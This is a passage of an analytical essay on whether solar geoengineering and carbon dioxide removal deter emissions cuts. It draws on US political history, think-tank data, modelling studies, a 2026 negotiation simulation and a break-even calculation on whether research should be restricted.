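A legislator who votes against a climate bill may have to propose an alternative. Solar geoengineering is a convenient one because it looks cheap and the only immediate step is more research. In *Geoengineering: the Gamble*, Gernot Wagner suggests that "mitigation obstruction" can be a better name for this use of geoengineering than "moral hazard".

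Let g be what a legislator gains by opposing the bill, such as support from donors or local employers, and let k be the political cost of seeming to do nothing about warming. The legislator opposes the bill if g > k. A respectable-sounding alternative lowers the cost by a, so the condition becomes:

g > k − a

If a legislator would gain 4 by opposing a bill to cut emissions but lose 6, the legislator supports the bill. If geoengineering reduces the loss from 6 to 3, the legislator opposes the bill. This can happen even if the technology does not work and voters have not changed their minds about emissions cuts.

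But opponents may already have another excuse, such as a promise to help people adapt to warming. Suppose that excuse lowers the cost by b, and legislators use whichever excuse lowers it more. Geoengineering then matters only if a is larger than b. If the promise of adaptation already lowers the cost by 3, the legislator in the example would have opposed the bill anyway.

Duncan McLaren thinks such organised actors matter more than individual attitudes. In his letter to Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that politicians and businesses have stronger incentives than individuals to seize on excuses for delay. He also complained that most modelling studies assume away the technical and political limits that would make their carefully adjusted interventions impossible in practice. If he is right, research could make geoengineering a more credible excuse for delay (raising a) even if the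 researchers support deep emissions cuts.

But having an incentive to use an excuse is not the same as using it.

### Instead of emissions cuts, or alongside them?

Gingrich is the clearest case of someone proposing geoengineering instead of emissions cuts. His article, "Stop the Green Pig", appeared in the conservative magazine *Human Events* on 3 June 2008, three days before a decisive Senate vote on the bill. He wrote that geoengineering could address concerns about warming for "just a few billion dollars a year", and presented it as an alternative to penalising ordinary Americans.

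The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, started a geoengineering project in 2008. Collomb's *US Conservative and Libertarian Experts and Solar Geoengineering* describes a 2007 paper in which two AEI experts, Lee Lane and Samuel Thernstrom, attacked the Kyoto Protocol, an international emissions treaty, as weak and expensive. They wanted governments to fund technology and solar geoengineering research instead of trying to reduce emissions. A year earlier, Lane had written that solar geoengineering would need "no government-imposed lifestyle changes".

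Other conservatives proposed using geoengineering to replace only some emissions cuts. In December 2009, Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Manhattan Institute wrote that successful geoengineering would allow "far smaller reductions in carbon use" and buy time to learn more about warming.

*SuperFreakonomics*, a bestseller by the economist Steven Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner, brought the idea to a much larger audience in 2009. They argued that putting sulphur into the stratosphere would be far cheaper than rebuilding the world economy around clean energy, in effect proposing it as a substitute for deep emissions cuts. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist they had interviewed, objected to how they presented his views and continued to call for an end to emissions.

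The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg took a more mixed position. In 2009 his Copenhagen Consensus Center asked five economists to rank 15 responses to climate change by their costs and benefits. Research into brightening clouds over the sea came first, research into clean energy second and research into stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) third. Three versions of a global carbon tax came last. Lane and J. Eric Bickel, who also wrote on geoengineering for AEI, had supplied the analysis of climate engineering.

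In November 2017, two subcommittees of the House science committee held a hearing on geoengineering. Lamar Smith, the Republican who chaired the full committee and had often disputed mainstream climate science, said the country should look to technology instead of costly government mandates. The scientists who testified supported research but did not present geoengineering as a replacement for emissions cuts. Supporters of research and opponents of regulation could therefore both cite the hearing.

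### How often sceptic groups use the argument

Such examples can make the argument seem more common than it was. To measure how often conservatives used it, Collomb searched the websites of ten American free-market think tanks, including several well known for disputing climate science. He found only 100 relevant references to solar geoengineering up to the end of 2018, and 35 were from AEI. The table gives his figures for four of the think tanks.

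| Think tank | References to climate change | References to solar geoengineering | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Enterprise Institute | 1,230 | 35 | 2.8% |
| Manhattan Institute | 416 | 6 | 1.4% |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | 9,050 | 8 | 0.09% |
| Heritage Foundation | 12,959 | 1 | 0.01% |

Of the 100 references, 64 supported research funding, 29 were neutral and 7 were hostile. Collomb counted any support for public research funding as favourable, whether or not the text proposed geoengineering as a replacement for mitigation. When he read the texts, he found that supporters often, though not always, presented it as an alternative to emissions policy.

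He also found that some critics had exaggerated the connection. Clive Hamilton had written that the Heartland Institute, a prominent sceptic group, enthusiastically endorsed geoengineering. But Heartland had no official position, and Hamilton's claim seemed to depend on one outside expert's talk at its 2008 conference. Heartland's website also carried an article that ridiculed geoengineering because its author did not believe that humans were warming the planet.

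That article points to a difficulty for sceptics, who cannot easily recommend a remedy for climate change if they say it is a hoax. Lane and Bickel complained in 2013 that conservatives rejected solar geoengineering for this reason and environmentalists rejected it on moral grounds, leaving the research with "no organized support".

References to geoengineering became more common after Crutzen's 2006 essay, which Collomb considers the turning point. There were 11 between its publication and the end of George W. Bush's presidency, and 69 during Barack Obama's eight years in office. The increase could also have a political cause, and the dates alone don't show which explanation is right. Congress came closest to capping emissions early in Obama's presidency, which gave opponents of a cap more reason to look for alternatives.

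Collomb counted what think tanks published online, so his study could not detect private lobbying or show how much influence each article had. Even so, if geoengineering had been one of these groups' main arguments against emissions cuts, they would probably have mentioned it more often. They usually argued that cuts would be ruinous or useless, and that economic growth would let Americans afford to adapt.

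### Have oil companies promoted it?

The Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL), a campaign group, made the fullest case against the industry in *Fuel to the Fire* (2019). The report alleged that fossil fuel interests had played a significant and largely unrecognised part in shaping research and public debate on solar geoengineering. Steven Feit, a co-author, said in DeSmog's *New Report Warns Geoengineering the Climate Is a 'Risky Distraction'* (2019) that after six decades of denial, oil companies were now calling climate change an engineering problem.

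Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, said in 2012 that climate change was "an engineering problem" with "engineering solutions". Critics often cite this as evidence that he supported geoengineering. Jesse Reynolds quoted the full passage in *Does the Fossil Fuel Industry Support Geoengineering?* (Legal Planet, 2019), a reply to CIEL. Tillerson meant adaptation, as he had just been talking about moving crop production as weather patterns changed. He was still playing down the need for emissions cuts, but the remark is not evidence that he favoured aerosols.

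Reynolds also disputed the importance of S. S. Penner, an engineer whose research centre in San Diego had started with a grant from the Gulf Oil Foundation. In 1984 Penner had called for careful study of global measures that would not restrict fossil fuels. Reynolds pointed out that Penner also favoured replacing fossil fuels "with deliberate speed", and that other researchers had cited the two relevant papers only 13 times in total. In Geoengineering Monitor's *Critics of Fuel to the Fire Fall Short on Evidence*, CIEL's side answered that Penner had been a key source for the US National Academy of Sciences' 1992 work. This reply is fair, because a paper with few citations can still matter if an influential report cites it, but it does not show that Gulf Oil directed Penner's work.

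Gingrich and Furchtgott-Roth both promoted solar geoengineering as a way to delay or minimise other climate action, so Reynolds was wrong to write that nobody had. He has stronger support for his claim that oil companies have not promoted it. Andreas Malm, a Marxist critic of both the fossil fuel industry and geoengineering, conceded in *The Future Is the Termination Shock* (2022) that no fossil fuel corporation of note was doing so.

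The campaigner Lili Fuhr (2022) wrote in a commentary that oil and gas companies had researched and patented "solar and other" geoengineering for decades. The industry's records on solar geoengineering and carbon capture are very different. It has a long history with carbon capture, which it first developed to extract more oil, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Companies can sell carbon capture together with fuel, but aerosols offer them no obvious product. To promote aerosols, they would also have to admit that warming was dangerous enough to justify dimming the sun.

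These reasons may weaken. David Keith, a leading advocate of research, wrote (Keith, 2019) that it was "very likely" that fossil fuel interests would eventually use geoengineering to fight limits on emissions, but he did not think this was a sufficient reason to abandon the research. If warming becomes impossible to deny and governments start to close oil fields, companies may find it more useful to argue for aerosols than they do now.

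### A fossil-funded group in a negotiation game

In October 2026, the press reported on a simulation at Queen Mary University of London that included a role for such interests. Danielle Young, who teaches international relations at the University of Leeds, organised it as part of *Exploring Geopolitical Tipping Points and Climate Cooling Strategies*, a £462,000 project funded by ARIA.

TecnoAndroid's *Geoingegneria solare, a Londra un gioco di guerra finisce male* describes a London war game in which a few dozen scientists, military officers, former officials and specialists in international relations played governments, campaign groups, Indigenous groups and technology companies at an emergency United Nations committee. The committee met in the present, in September 2027 and in September 2028. Nobody knew all the facts, and the stakes rose with each meeting.

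The game's negotiations went badly from the start, according to Chip's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026). The players representing the United States and China refused rules that might restrict their own research or help their rival. After reports of suspicious research flights, they accused one another and abandoned the talks. Some of the suspicions were false, but the delegations left believing that their rivals had secret programmes. News of climate disasters in later rounds hardly changed their positions, and the game ended without an agreement.

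One of the invented players was a non-governmental organisation with money from the fossil fuel industry. It claimed to support independent research, but it obstructed cooperation and weakened the position of the scientific advisers. This tactic is subtler than Gingrich's. A group can delay a decision by calling for more independent research, and other negotiators may find it hard to distinguish from a group that sincerely wants better evidence.

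The game is weak evidence about real companies because the organisers invented the group and its source of funding. It shows how such a group could behave but can't establish that one exists. The talks might have failed without the group, given how little the American and Chinese players trusted each other. The negotiators were also discussing rules for solar geoengineering, so the outcome is little evidence of whether the group would have weakened emissions cuts. The organisers told a 2026 conference, in *Exploring failure and frustration*, that they use such exercises to study decisions in "non-ideal scenarios", and they do not offer the simulation as a forecast.

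### The American right turns against geoengineering

In the 2017 hearing, House Republicans treated geoengineering as a promising innovation. In September 2025, a House subcommittee chaired by Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, held another hearing, titled "Playing God with the Weather". Two months earlier, Greene had introduced the Clear Skies Act, which would make it a federal crime to release substances into the air to change the weather, the temperature or the amount of sunlight.

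Tennessee had already banned such releases in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in June 2025. In Florida, offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, and the state must provide a way for residents to report suspected activity. These laws can stop outdoor experiments as well as deployment, but not computer modelling.

Belief in the chemtrails theory helped drive this change, although the lines behind aircraft are mostly ice crystals. In Tennessee's debate, a Republican senator who supported the ban talked about criss-crossing lines in the sky. The belief was not always partisan. Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner's analysis of a 2016 survey found that about 10% of Americans called the theory completely true and another 20–30% called it somewhat true, with no apparent difference between the parties.

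Opponents could also point to Make Sunsets, a California start-up that began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to companies and individuals. According to LatestLY's 2026 article *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, the company had released 213 balloons, although the quantities were too small to have a measurable effect on the climate. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company in April 2025. That July, the agency published web pages explaining ordinary aircraft trails and expressing concern about solar geoengineering.

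The Carnegie Endowment describes right-wing populist groups as a new source of opposition to solar geoengineering, which environmentalists have long opposed. A Republican politician whose voters fear chemtrails could now lose more support than they gain by citing stratospheric aerosols as an alternative to a carbon tax.

The change does not extend to everyone on the right or in business. TecnoAndroid reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX could be a candidate for such work, wrote in August 2026 that large-scale geoengineering would be necessary. The state laws show how some Republican politicians see the issue, but they are weak evidence of what investors, or conservatives in other countries, think.

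### Who gains from the idea?

Fuhr argues that geoengineering gives large polluters a "get-out-of-jail-free card". However, Surprise and Sapinski (2022) found in *Economic interests and ideologies behind solar geoengineering research in the United States* that support for solar geoengineering research now comes mostly from interests aligned with technology and finance. A start-up that sells cooling needs deployment to make money, so it has a stronger reason than an oil company to want it. The start-up does not necessarily want weaker mitigation, but a company that sells cooling credits benefits if customers accept the credits as offsets for their emissions.

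In *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* (Breakthrough Journal, July 2026), Ted Nordhaus, a long-standing critic of the environmental movement, wrote that the idea entered mainstream debate through *SuperFreakonomics* as "something of a troll", a provocation aimed at environmentalists who said that climate change was a catastrophe but rejected a cheap response to it. Nordhaus had supported research for years, but he now thinks politicians are more likely to use the technology in a "fake emergency" than in a real one, because it would let them act decisively without asking voters to pay more or consume less.

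In this account, the people who exaggerate climate change create the demand for geoengineering, so sceptics do not have to promote it. Nordhaus's argument partly depends on his view that warming has so far had only marginal effects on human societies, which many climate researchers would reject. But his point about politicians also applies in a real emergency, and it overlaps with McLaren's, since both expect leaders to choose an option that spares them a fight over emissions.

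The November 2026 introduction to *Planetary Power*, a collection of articles on what states and industries want from geoengineering, described those interests as "inchoate but evolving quickly" (Lazard, 2026). That is a good reason to be cautious about any account that names a single beneficiary for the whole field.

### Would opponents have found another argument?

The 2008 climate bill is the best test of whether the argument changed a policy, because Gingrich aimed his article at a particular vote. The Senate voted 48 to 36 to move the bill forward, 12 votes short of the 60 it needed. The geoengineering argument could have decided the outcome only if it had lost the bill 12 votes in three days.

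Opponents of the bill had many other arguments. Hill Heat's *Conservative Senators Compare Lieberman-Warner to New Deal, Oppose "Expansion of Government"* quotes Senator Chuck Grassley complaining that the bill would create "a raft of new government spending programs". Four months after the vote, a Senate committee web page by Marc Morano, *House Democrats Push Climate Tax While Negotiating Fiscal Bailout* (2008), put the bill's cost at $6.7 trillion. Senators could justify voting against it on these grounds without mentioning aerosols. Wagner made a similar point about Gingrich's article, adding that "that's exactly what Gingrich would say".

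By the 2012 presidential campaign, Gingrich had backed away from saying that humans were warming the planet, as The Christian Science Monitor noted in *Using geo engineering to combat global warming*. He moved in the opposite direction to the opponents McLaren described in his 2014 article *Schrödinger's SRM*, who retreated from denial towards geoengineering.

The events of 2025 also suggest that American opponents of climate policy can weaken mitigation without relying on geoengineering. In July, the month Greene introduced her bill, a Republican Congress cut back tax credits for wind and solar power, even though the party had become more hostile to geoengineering.

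No published case shows a government dropping or weakening a climate law because someone cited solar geoengineering. Judging by the American evidence, solar geoengineering has probably had almost no effect as a political excuse so far, partly because opponents of emissions cuts have succeeded well enough by citing cost, doubt about the science and promises of adaptation. Those arguments may not always work. Where nearly all voters want action on warming, a politician who opposes emissions cuts would need an alternative that accepts the problem as serious, and encouraging research results could make solar geoengineering more useful for that purpose than adaptation.

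## How promised technologies enter targets and scenarios

A technology can delay emissions cuts even if nobody uses it as an excuse. Governments set climate targets partly with integrated assessment models, which calculate the cheapest way to keep warming below a limit. If modellers add a technology that could help later in the century, the cheapest path usually includes smaller near-term cuts. Officials who base a target on that path may therefore delay cuts without caring any less about the climate.

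Modellers have relied on carbon dioxide removal (CDR) for about two decades, so there is a record of how it entered targets and scenarios, which solar geoengineering lacks.

### How a future technology slows cuts today

Suppose a temperature limit allows another 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year. If emissions fall in a straight line, they must reach zero in 30 years. Modellers then add a technology that can remove 200 billion tonnes late in the century. Total emissions can now be 800 billion tonnes, so the decline can take 40 years. Both paths end at the same temperature in the model, but if the removal never happens, the slower one ends about 0.09°C warmer.

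The models tend to select late removal because they discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne for $200 in 60 years' time counts as about $11 today, which is less than the $50 it would cost to cut a tonne of emissions now.

McLaren (2020), in *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques*, describes an example from a study of the European Union's energy system, which had a target of cutting emissions by 80% by 2050. Without bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which is burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, the cheapest path cut emissions from buildings by 87% and from industry by 78%. With BECCS, those cuts fell to 36% and 65%. Almost 90% of the carbon dioxide removal from BECCS replaced emissions cuts elsewhere.

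Renovating buildings takes decades, so a government that waited to see whether bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) worked could not easily switch back to renovation if it failed. Grant (2021) used a global model to study the relationship between emissions cuts and carbon removal, and called mitigation deterrence a risky and unethical wager.

Carbon credits can also delay investment in cutting emissions. *Unleashing the combined potential of bio-based carbon dioxide removal* finds that, under its baseline assumptions, Germany is unlikely to reach its 2045 net-zero target without credits for 70 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The credits are cheaper in the short term, so the lowest-cost path in its model postpones investment in renewables and domestic carbon removal.

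### Five kinds of target

McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020), argue that promised technologies have repeatedly entered climate targets and scenarios since the first climate treaty. They divide this history into five phases, each with its own way of expressing the climate goal and its own promised technologies.

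| Phase and key meeting | How governments and analysts expressed the goal | Prominent technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable greenhouse gas concentrations | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts by a given date | Efficiency, switching fuels, early carbon capture |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Parts per million of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture on fossil fuel plants, with BECCS emerging |
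| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A total budget of emissions | BECCS |
| Paris, 2015 | A limit on temperature | BECCS, direct air capture and other removal |

The unit of a target affects which technologies can help meet it. Carbon removal makes little sense for meeting a limit on one power station's emissions, but it fits easily into a global budget, where a tonne removed in 2080 cancels a tonne emitted now. The agreed goal also came to depend on removal. Removal began as a cheaper option, but as emissions kept rising, modellers could find hardly any path to the goal without large amounts of it.

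McLaren and Markusson call these "technologies of prevarication", though they accept that people often made the promises in good faith. Carbon capture is their clearest example. Its supporters expected it to cut a fossil fuel plant's emissions by up to 90%, and companies went on building plants that were "ready" for it but installed little of the equipment.

Their history gives good evidence that expectations and targets shaped each other, but weaker evidence that the promises caused the delay, because governments that wanted to avoid expensive cuts might have delayed anyway. Most of the national examples are British, and the account concentrates on technologies that disappointed. Solar panels and wind turbines, which were also once promises, became cheaper and spread faster than many modellers expected.

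### McLaren's worst case

In his other 2020 paper, McLaren estimated how much extra carbon could reach the atmosphere by 2100 if reliance on CDR went badly wrong. He started from scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C and added up three effects:

| Effect | Main assumption | Extra carbon if scenarios use little removal (billion tonnes) | Extra carbon if they use a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | 70% of the planned removal replaces emissions cuts, and none of it happens | 50 | 229 |
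| Rebounds | Companies use captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil, and energy crops displace forests and farmland | 25 | 134 |
| Imagined offsets | No remaining cut that costs more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide takes place | 297 | 182 |
| Total, with rounding | | 371 | 545 |

McLaren illustrates imagined offsets with an example in which volunteers plant trees that will absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees may each feel entitled to emit another 100 tonnes. Each decision seems reasonable by itself, but together they could add 400 tonnes to the air while the trees absorb only 100.

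To estimate this effect, he started with 543 billion tonnes of carbon in emissions cuts that would cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, then subtracted the emissions that the 1.5°C limit still allowed and the removal already in the scenarios. For scenarios with a lot of removal, this leaves 543 − 80 − 281 = 182 billion tonnes. Scenarios with less removal leave a larger amount of expensive cuts for people to avoid, so this effect shrinks as the other effects grow.

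The totals, given in tonnes of carbon, are equivalent to about 1,360–2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 34–50 years of emissions at the present rate. At the middle estimate of climate sensitivity, the extra warming would be 0.6–0.9°C. It would reach McLaren's highest figure, 1.4°C, only with both the largest total and a very sensitive climate.

This was a "plausible worst-case" calculation, not a forecast. The figure for imagined offsets assumes, without observational evidence, that people abandon every expensive emissions cut. Excluding that figure lowers the total to 75–363 billion tonnes and the extra warming to roughly 0.1–0.6°C. The other two effects are also hard to combine, because removal that never gets built cannot produce much extra oil. McLaren recognised this and noted that the worst case would require companies to build projects that then fail. He also left out helpful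 responses, such as faster emissions cuts prompted by alarm about the land BECCS needs.

McLaren did not think his results justified halting or reducing research on removal. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* that the deterrent effect depends on policy design, and that separate requirements for emission cuts and removal, which McLaren also favours, could help prevent it.

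### Has carbon removal delayed real cuts?

Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, reviewed the evidence and found that deterrence is common in modelled pathways. Researchers disagree about whether it occurs in the real world, and their answers depend largely on whether they study individuals or political and economic structures. Carton and colleagues favour the structural approach and want researchers to accept more kinds of evidence.

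*Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay* (2024), by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, introduced and compared a set of European case studies. In Denmark, officials and industry gave a surprisingly large role in climate policy to biochar, a charcoal that stores carbon in soil. This allowed intensive livestock farming to continue largely unchanged, although nobody knows whether biochar can reach the necessary scale. European Union rules let countries use carbon stored in land and forests to offset some emissions from transport and other sectors. In Switzerland, policymakers rarely discussed which emissions were truly impossible to avoid, so the amount that removal would have to cover went largely unchallenged.

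These cases show that removal has entered real policies, but not how much faster emissions would have fallen without it. Markusson, Buck and colleagues doubt that anyone could isolate deterrence as a single piece of evidence. Their doubt is reasonable because the process is spread across many institutions, but it also makes the claim that removal deters mitigation hard to disprove, since a critic could interpret almost any policy that mentions removal as a risk of delay.

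The Swiss interviewees often said that the world needs "all the options". Markusson et al. argue in a later article that the similar phrase "we need to do both" does little to prevent deterrence unless speakers explain what it means. They recommend saying plainly that removal can play only a small part compared with emissions cuts.

Studies of companies come closer to measuring an effect. *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies* (Stolz and Probst, 2025) examined 89 multinational companies that together used a quarter of all carbon credits retired in 2022. It found no significant difference between the climate strategies of companies that bought credits and those that did not. The five biggest buyers' spending on credits averaged only 1% of their capital investment, so credits were probably too small an expense to change their plans. However, a study of 89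 companies could have missed a modest effect, and this one covered carbon credits in general, many of which pay for avoided emissions rather than removal.

Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) compared companies before and after they adopted net-zero targets with similar companies that had not yet done so. They found little evidence of large or immediate emissions reductions. Distant targets may therefore achieve little in the short term, but this does not show that companies cut emissions less because of the prospect of carbon removal.

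Opportunities to substitute carbon dioxide removal (CDR) for emissions cuts are growing. According to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, more than 100 countries have net-zero targets, which imply some use of CDR. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland are exploring ways to let newer removal methods count in regulatory schemes.

### The earlier dispute over adaptation

In the 1990s, many environmentalists were reluctant to discuss adapting to climate change because they feared it would sound like giving up on prevention. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that faith in adaptation was "a kind of laziness", a view he later withdrew. As late as 2007, Roger Pielke and three colleagues published "Lifting the taboo on adaptation" in *Nature*. Jebari and colleagues observe that the argument over geoengineering resembles the earlier one over adaptation.

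Adaptation then became a normal part of climate policy. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 required regular assessments of climate risks and set a legally binding emissions target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 combined an adaptation goal with limits on warming. Global emissions kept rising, but governments adopted many more climate laws, and the warming that analysts expect under existing policies has fallen. Mitigation did not collapse, as some had feared it would, although nobody knows how policy would have developed if adaptation had stayed taboo.

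Aldy drew on this history in his reply to Bodansky and Parker. He attributed the growing acceptance of adaptation to three decades of insufficient emissions cuts, which gave people stronger reasons to protect themselves. If he is right, a pattern of weak mitigation and extensive adaptation in some countries would not be evidence that adaptation deters mitigation, because the weak mitigation came first. Jebari and colleagues add that building a sea wall may remind people of climate change and make them more willing to cut emissions.

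Adaptation is an imperfect guide to geoengineering because, unlike carbon removal, it cannot be counted towards emissions or temperature targets. A sea wall, for example, does not reduce a country's net emissions or lower the global temperature. Adaptation mainly provides evidence about attitudes and political will.

### What Bodansky and Parker's cases show

Bodansky and Parker used ocean iron fertilisation and British climate policy to argue that experience has not supported the fear of moral hazard. They thought banning field trials of iron fertilisation could have created the problem opponents feared, because claims that it was safe and effective would have gone untested and governments might have tried it on a large scale in a crisis. By 2021, fewer than 10% of experts who favoured a mix of carbon removal methods wanted to include iron fertilisation.

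But Bodansky and Parker also report that policymakers and funders moved on to more promising kinds of carbon removal. In the same years, modellers were adding large amounts of BECCS to their scenarios. Research can therefore discredit one technology without reducing reliance on future technology as a whole.

In their British case, Bodansky and Parker thought a Conservative-led government, which Britain had for most of the 2010s, might have preferred engineering to regulation. But Britain adopted the net-zero target and, in 2021, passed a law to cut emissions by 78% from 1990 levels by 2035. This is useful evidence against the idea that any official interest in aerosols quickly weakens climate policy. The case can't show what happens when aerosols enter targets, because British targets count greenhouse gases and never included aerosols.

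The reply from Lancaster University objected to the focus on individuals and also disputed Bodansky and Parker's reading of the Cultural Cognition Project's experiment. It argued that the participants' slightly greater concern about the climate illustrated moral hazard, since they had heard about a response that would not restrict their emissions. That claim is too strong, because the experiment did not measure support for emissions cuts.

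The reply's stronger objection to the comparison with iron fertilisation concerns what experiments can reveal. Researchers could fertilise a patch of ocean and see whether the carbon sank. A small release of aerosols can show how particles behave in the stratosphere, but only a long, global intervention would show how the climate responds. Outdoor research is therefore less likely to settle whether aerosols work as a substitute for emissions cuts.

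### Have aerosols entered targets yet?

McLaren and Markusson expected solar geoengineering to be the next promised technology to enter targets and scenarios. Aerosols could help a government meet a temperature target, though not an emissions target. If politicians kept asking for scenarios that met the Paris limits as the carbon budget ran out, modellers would have "little choice" but to include solar geoengineering.

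As of October 2026, no national target, major official scenario or government-run carbon market is known to rely on solar geoengineering. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change stated in 2018 that none of the pathways it assessed for 1.5°C included it. Carbon markets and national pledges under the Paris Agreement mostly count greenhouse gases. The company Make Sunsets sells its "cooling credits" to voluntary buyers outside those markets. Before the credits could be sold in those markets, regulators would have to decide how much short-lived cooling equals a tonne of carbon dioxide that lasts for centuries.

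The idea is more common in discussions of overshoot, in which warming passes a limit and later comes back down. *Unpacking Solar Geoengineering Governance Challenges* (Rotiroti, 2024) describes an influential sketch, the "napkin diagram", in which emissions cuts and carbon dioxide removal (CDR) slowly bring warming under control while solar geoengineering lowers peak warming.

The sketch presents aerosols as an addition to emissions cuts, but it could also make slower cuts look acceptable. Masking 0.3°C of warming would hide the effect of about 670 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 17 years of emissions at the present rate. Removing that much carbon dioxide at 10 billion tonnes a year would take 67 years, and the spraying would have to continue for most of that time. Such a plan would depend on both aerosol spraying and large-scale carbon removal, which are unproven.

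Whether a scenario that includes solar geoengineering weakens mitigation depends on how modellers build it. Many climate modellers add aerosols to a fixed emissions path to study rainfall or temperature, so the aerosols cannot change the emissions cuts. They can change the cuts in economic models that calculate both together. In the model that Belaia and colleagues used, adding solar geoengineering delayed net zero by 26 years. That was an academic exercise, but an official scenario built in the same way would give governments a reason to set looser near-term targets.

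### Why emissions data would not reveal the effect

If the prospect of aerosols lengthened a steady decline to zero emissions from 30 years to 33, annual emissions after five years would be only about 0.6 billion tonnes higher than otherwise. The pandemic cut emissions by roughly three times that amount in 2020. Changes in gas prices, economic growth and the weather could easily hide the difference.

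The effect could also take years to appear. A looser target affects which power stations, factories and heating systems people build, which then emit for decades. By the time the extra emissions are large enough to measure, several governments may have changed the policy for other reasons.

Planning documents would show the effect sooner. Researchers could run the model behind a national target with and without the new technology, as the European energy study did with BECCS, and see which path the government followed. For solar geoengineering, an early sign would be an official scenario in which aerosols lower the temperature and the emissions cuts planned for the next ten years shrink.

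## Does predicted misuse by others justify restricting research?

Even if research on solar geoengineering does weaken mitigation, governments need a further reason to restrict it, because people can misuse almost any useful knowledge. The argument for restriction has four steps:

1. Research on solar geoengineering will lead other people to cut emissions less than they otherwise would.
2. The harm from those lost cuts will be greater than the benefit of the research.
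3. Researchers and their funders must take account of wrongs they can foresee other people committing.
4. Governments should therefore restrict the research.

The prediction that other people will cut emissions less is far from established. Most experiments on citizens do not find the effect, games and models have produced results in both directions, and the best-documented cases in real policy involve carbon dioxide removal (CDR) rather than solar geoengineering. According to Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research*, critics most often expect over-reliance to result from "normalization", in which governments that start to weigh solar geoengineering alongside other responses to warming become more likely to use it, even if the evidence does not support doing so.

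Someone who accepts this prediction can still reject the conclusion that research should be restricted. The lost emissions cuts may be small compared with the benefits of research, people other than the researchers may be to blame for them, or there may be a better remedy.

### How much deterrence would cancel the benefit?

Suppose research creates a 20% chance of an option that would lower the global temperature by 0.5°C. On average, the option is worth 0.1°C. If p is the chance that research adds, c is the cooling and k is the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide, the extra emissions that would cancel the benefit are:

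break-even emissions = p × c / k

With k at about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the break-even amount is about 220 billion tonnes, or five to six years of global emissions at 40 billion tonnes a year. A straight-line decline to zero that took 41 years instead of 30 would also add about 220 billion tonnes. Across the likely range for k, the break-even amount is between about 160 and 370 billion tonnes.

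This calculation leaves out several factors that would lower the break-even amount. The warming from extra carbon dioxide would outlast the cooling from aerosols. If the spraying lasted 50 years and the extra warming lasted 250, about 44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or just over one year of emissions, would cancel the benefit. The 20% should also include only the chance that this research adds. If governments had a 15% chance of getting the same option without it, the research would add only 5 percentage points, and the break-even amount would be about 55 billion tonnes. The calculation also ignores ocean acidification, the side effects of spraying and the risk of termination shock.

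Other factors left out of the calculation favour research. Research might prevent a bad use of the technology as well as make a good one possible. A 5% chance of preventing a botched programme that would do as much harm as 1°C of warming would raise the break-even amount by about 110 billion tonnes. Cutting emissions less also saves money, and the cooling would be especially valuable if governments kept it for a world that turned out dangerously hot.

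The answer therefore depends heavily on how long the spraying would last and how much difference research would make. Research is probably worth the risk on most of these assumptions if it delays emissions cuts by only a few months, but critics have a strong case even on assumptions fairly generous to research if the delay is a decade.

Some opponents would reject the research even if its expected benefits outweighed its expected harms. *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application*, which discusses similar disputes over genetic engineering, distinguishes people who fear bad outcomes from people who think a technology is wrong in itself. It warns that the second group may present their objection as a worry about moral hazard.

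In *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research* (2014), the philosopher David Morrow accepted that an effective enough technology might justify some reduction in mitigation. He compared outcomes with a "baseline portfolio", the mix of climate policies that governments would choose if climate engineering were not available. In his view, research does harm if it leads governments to choose a worse mix, for instance by cutting mitigation too much or without proper planning.

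Morrow thought it was hard to know in advance whether research would have this result, so he recommended precautions such as studying a diverse range of questions, communicating carefully, and engaging early with the public and decision-makers. *A Talk By David Morrow* (Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment, 2015) reports his later conclusion that a modest research programme is morally permissible. His precautions are easy to adopt, but they apply only to researchers, and critics mostly worry about what politicians and companies will do with the findings.

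### Must researchers count other people's wrongs?

Philosophers have long debated a related question about a person's own future behaviour. In a 1986 paper, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a new book and is the best person to do it. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, and the next best would be for him to decline so that somebody else writes it. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome.

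Actualists think he should decline, because they judge each option by what he would actually do if he chose it. Possibilists think he should accept, because he could accept and then write the review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original version of the case to the philosopher Holly Goldman in 1978. Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, proposed evaluating options by "what agents would do were they to adopt them", in a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009).

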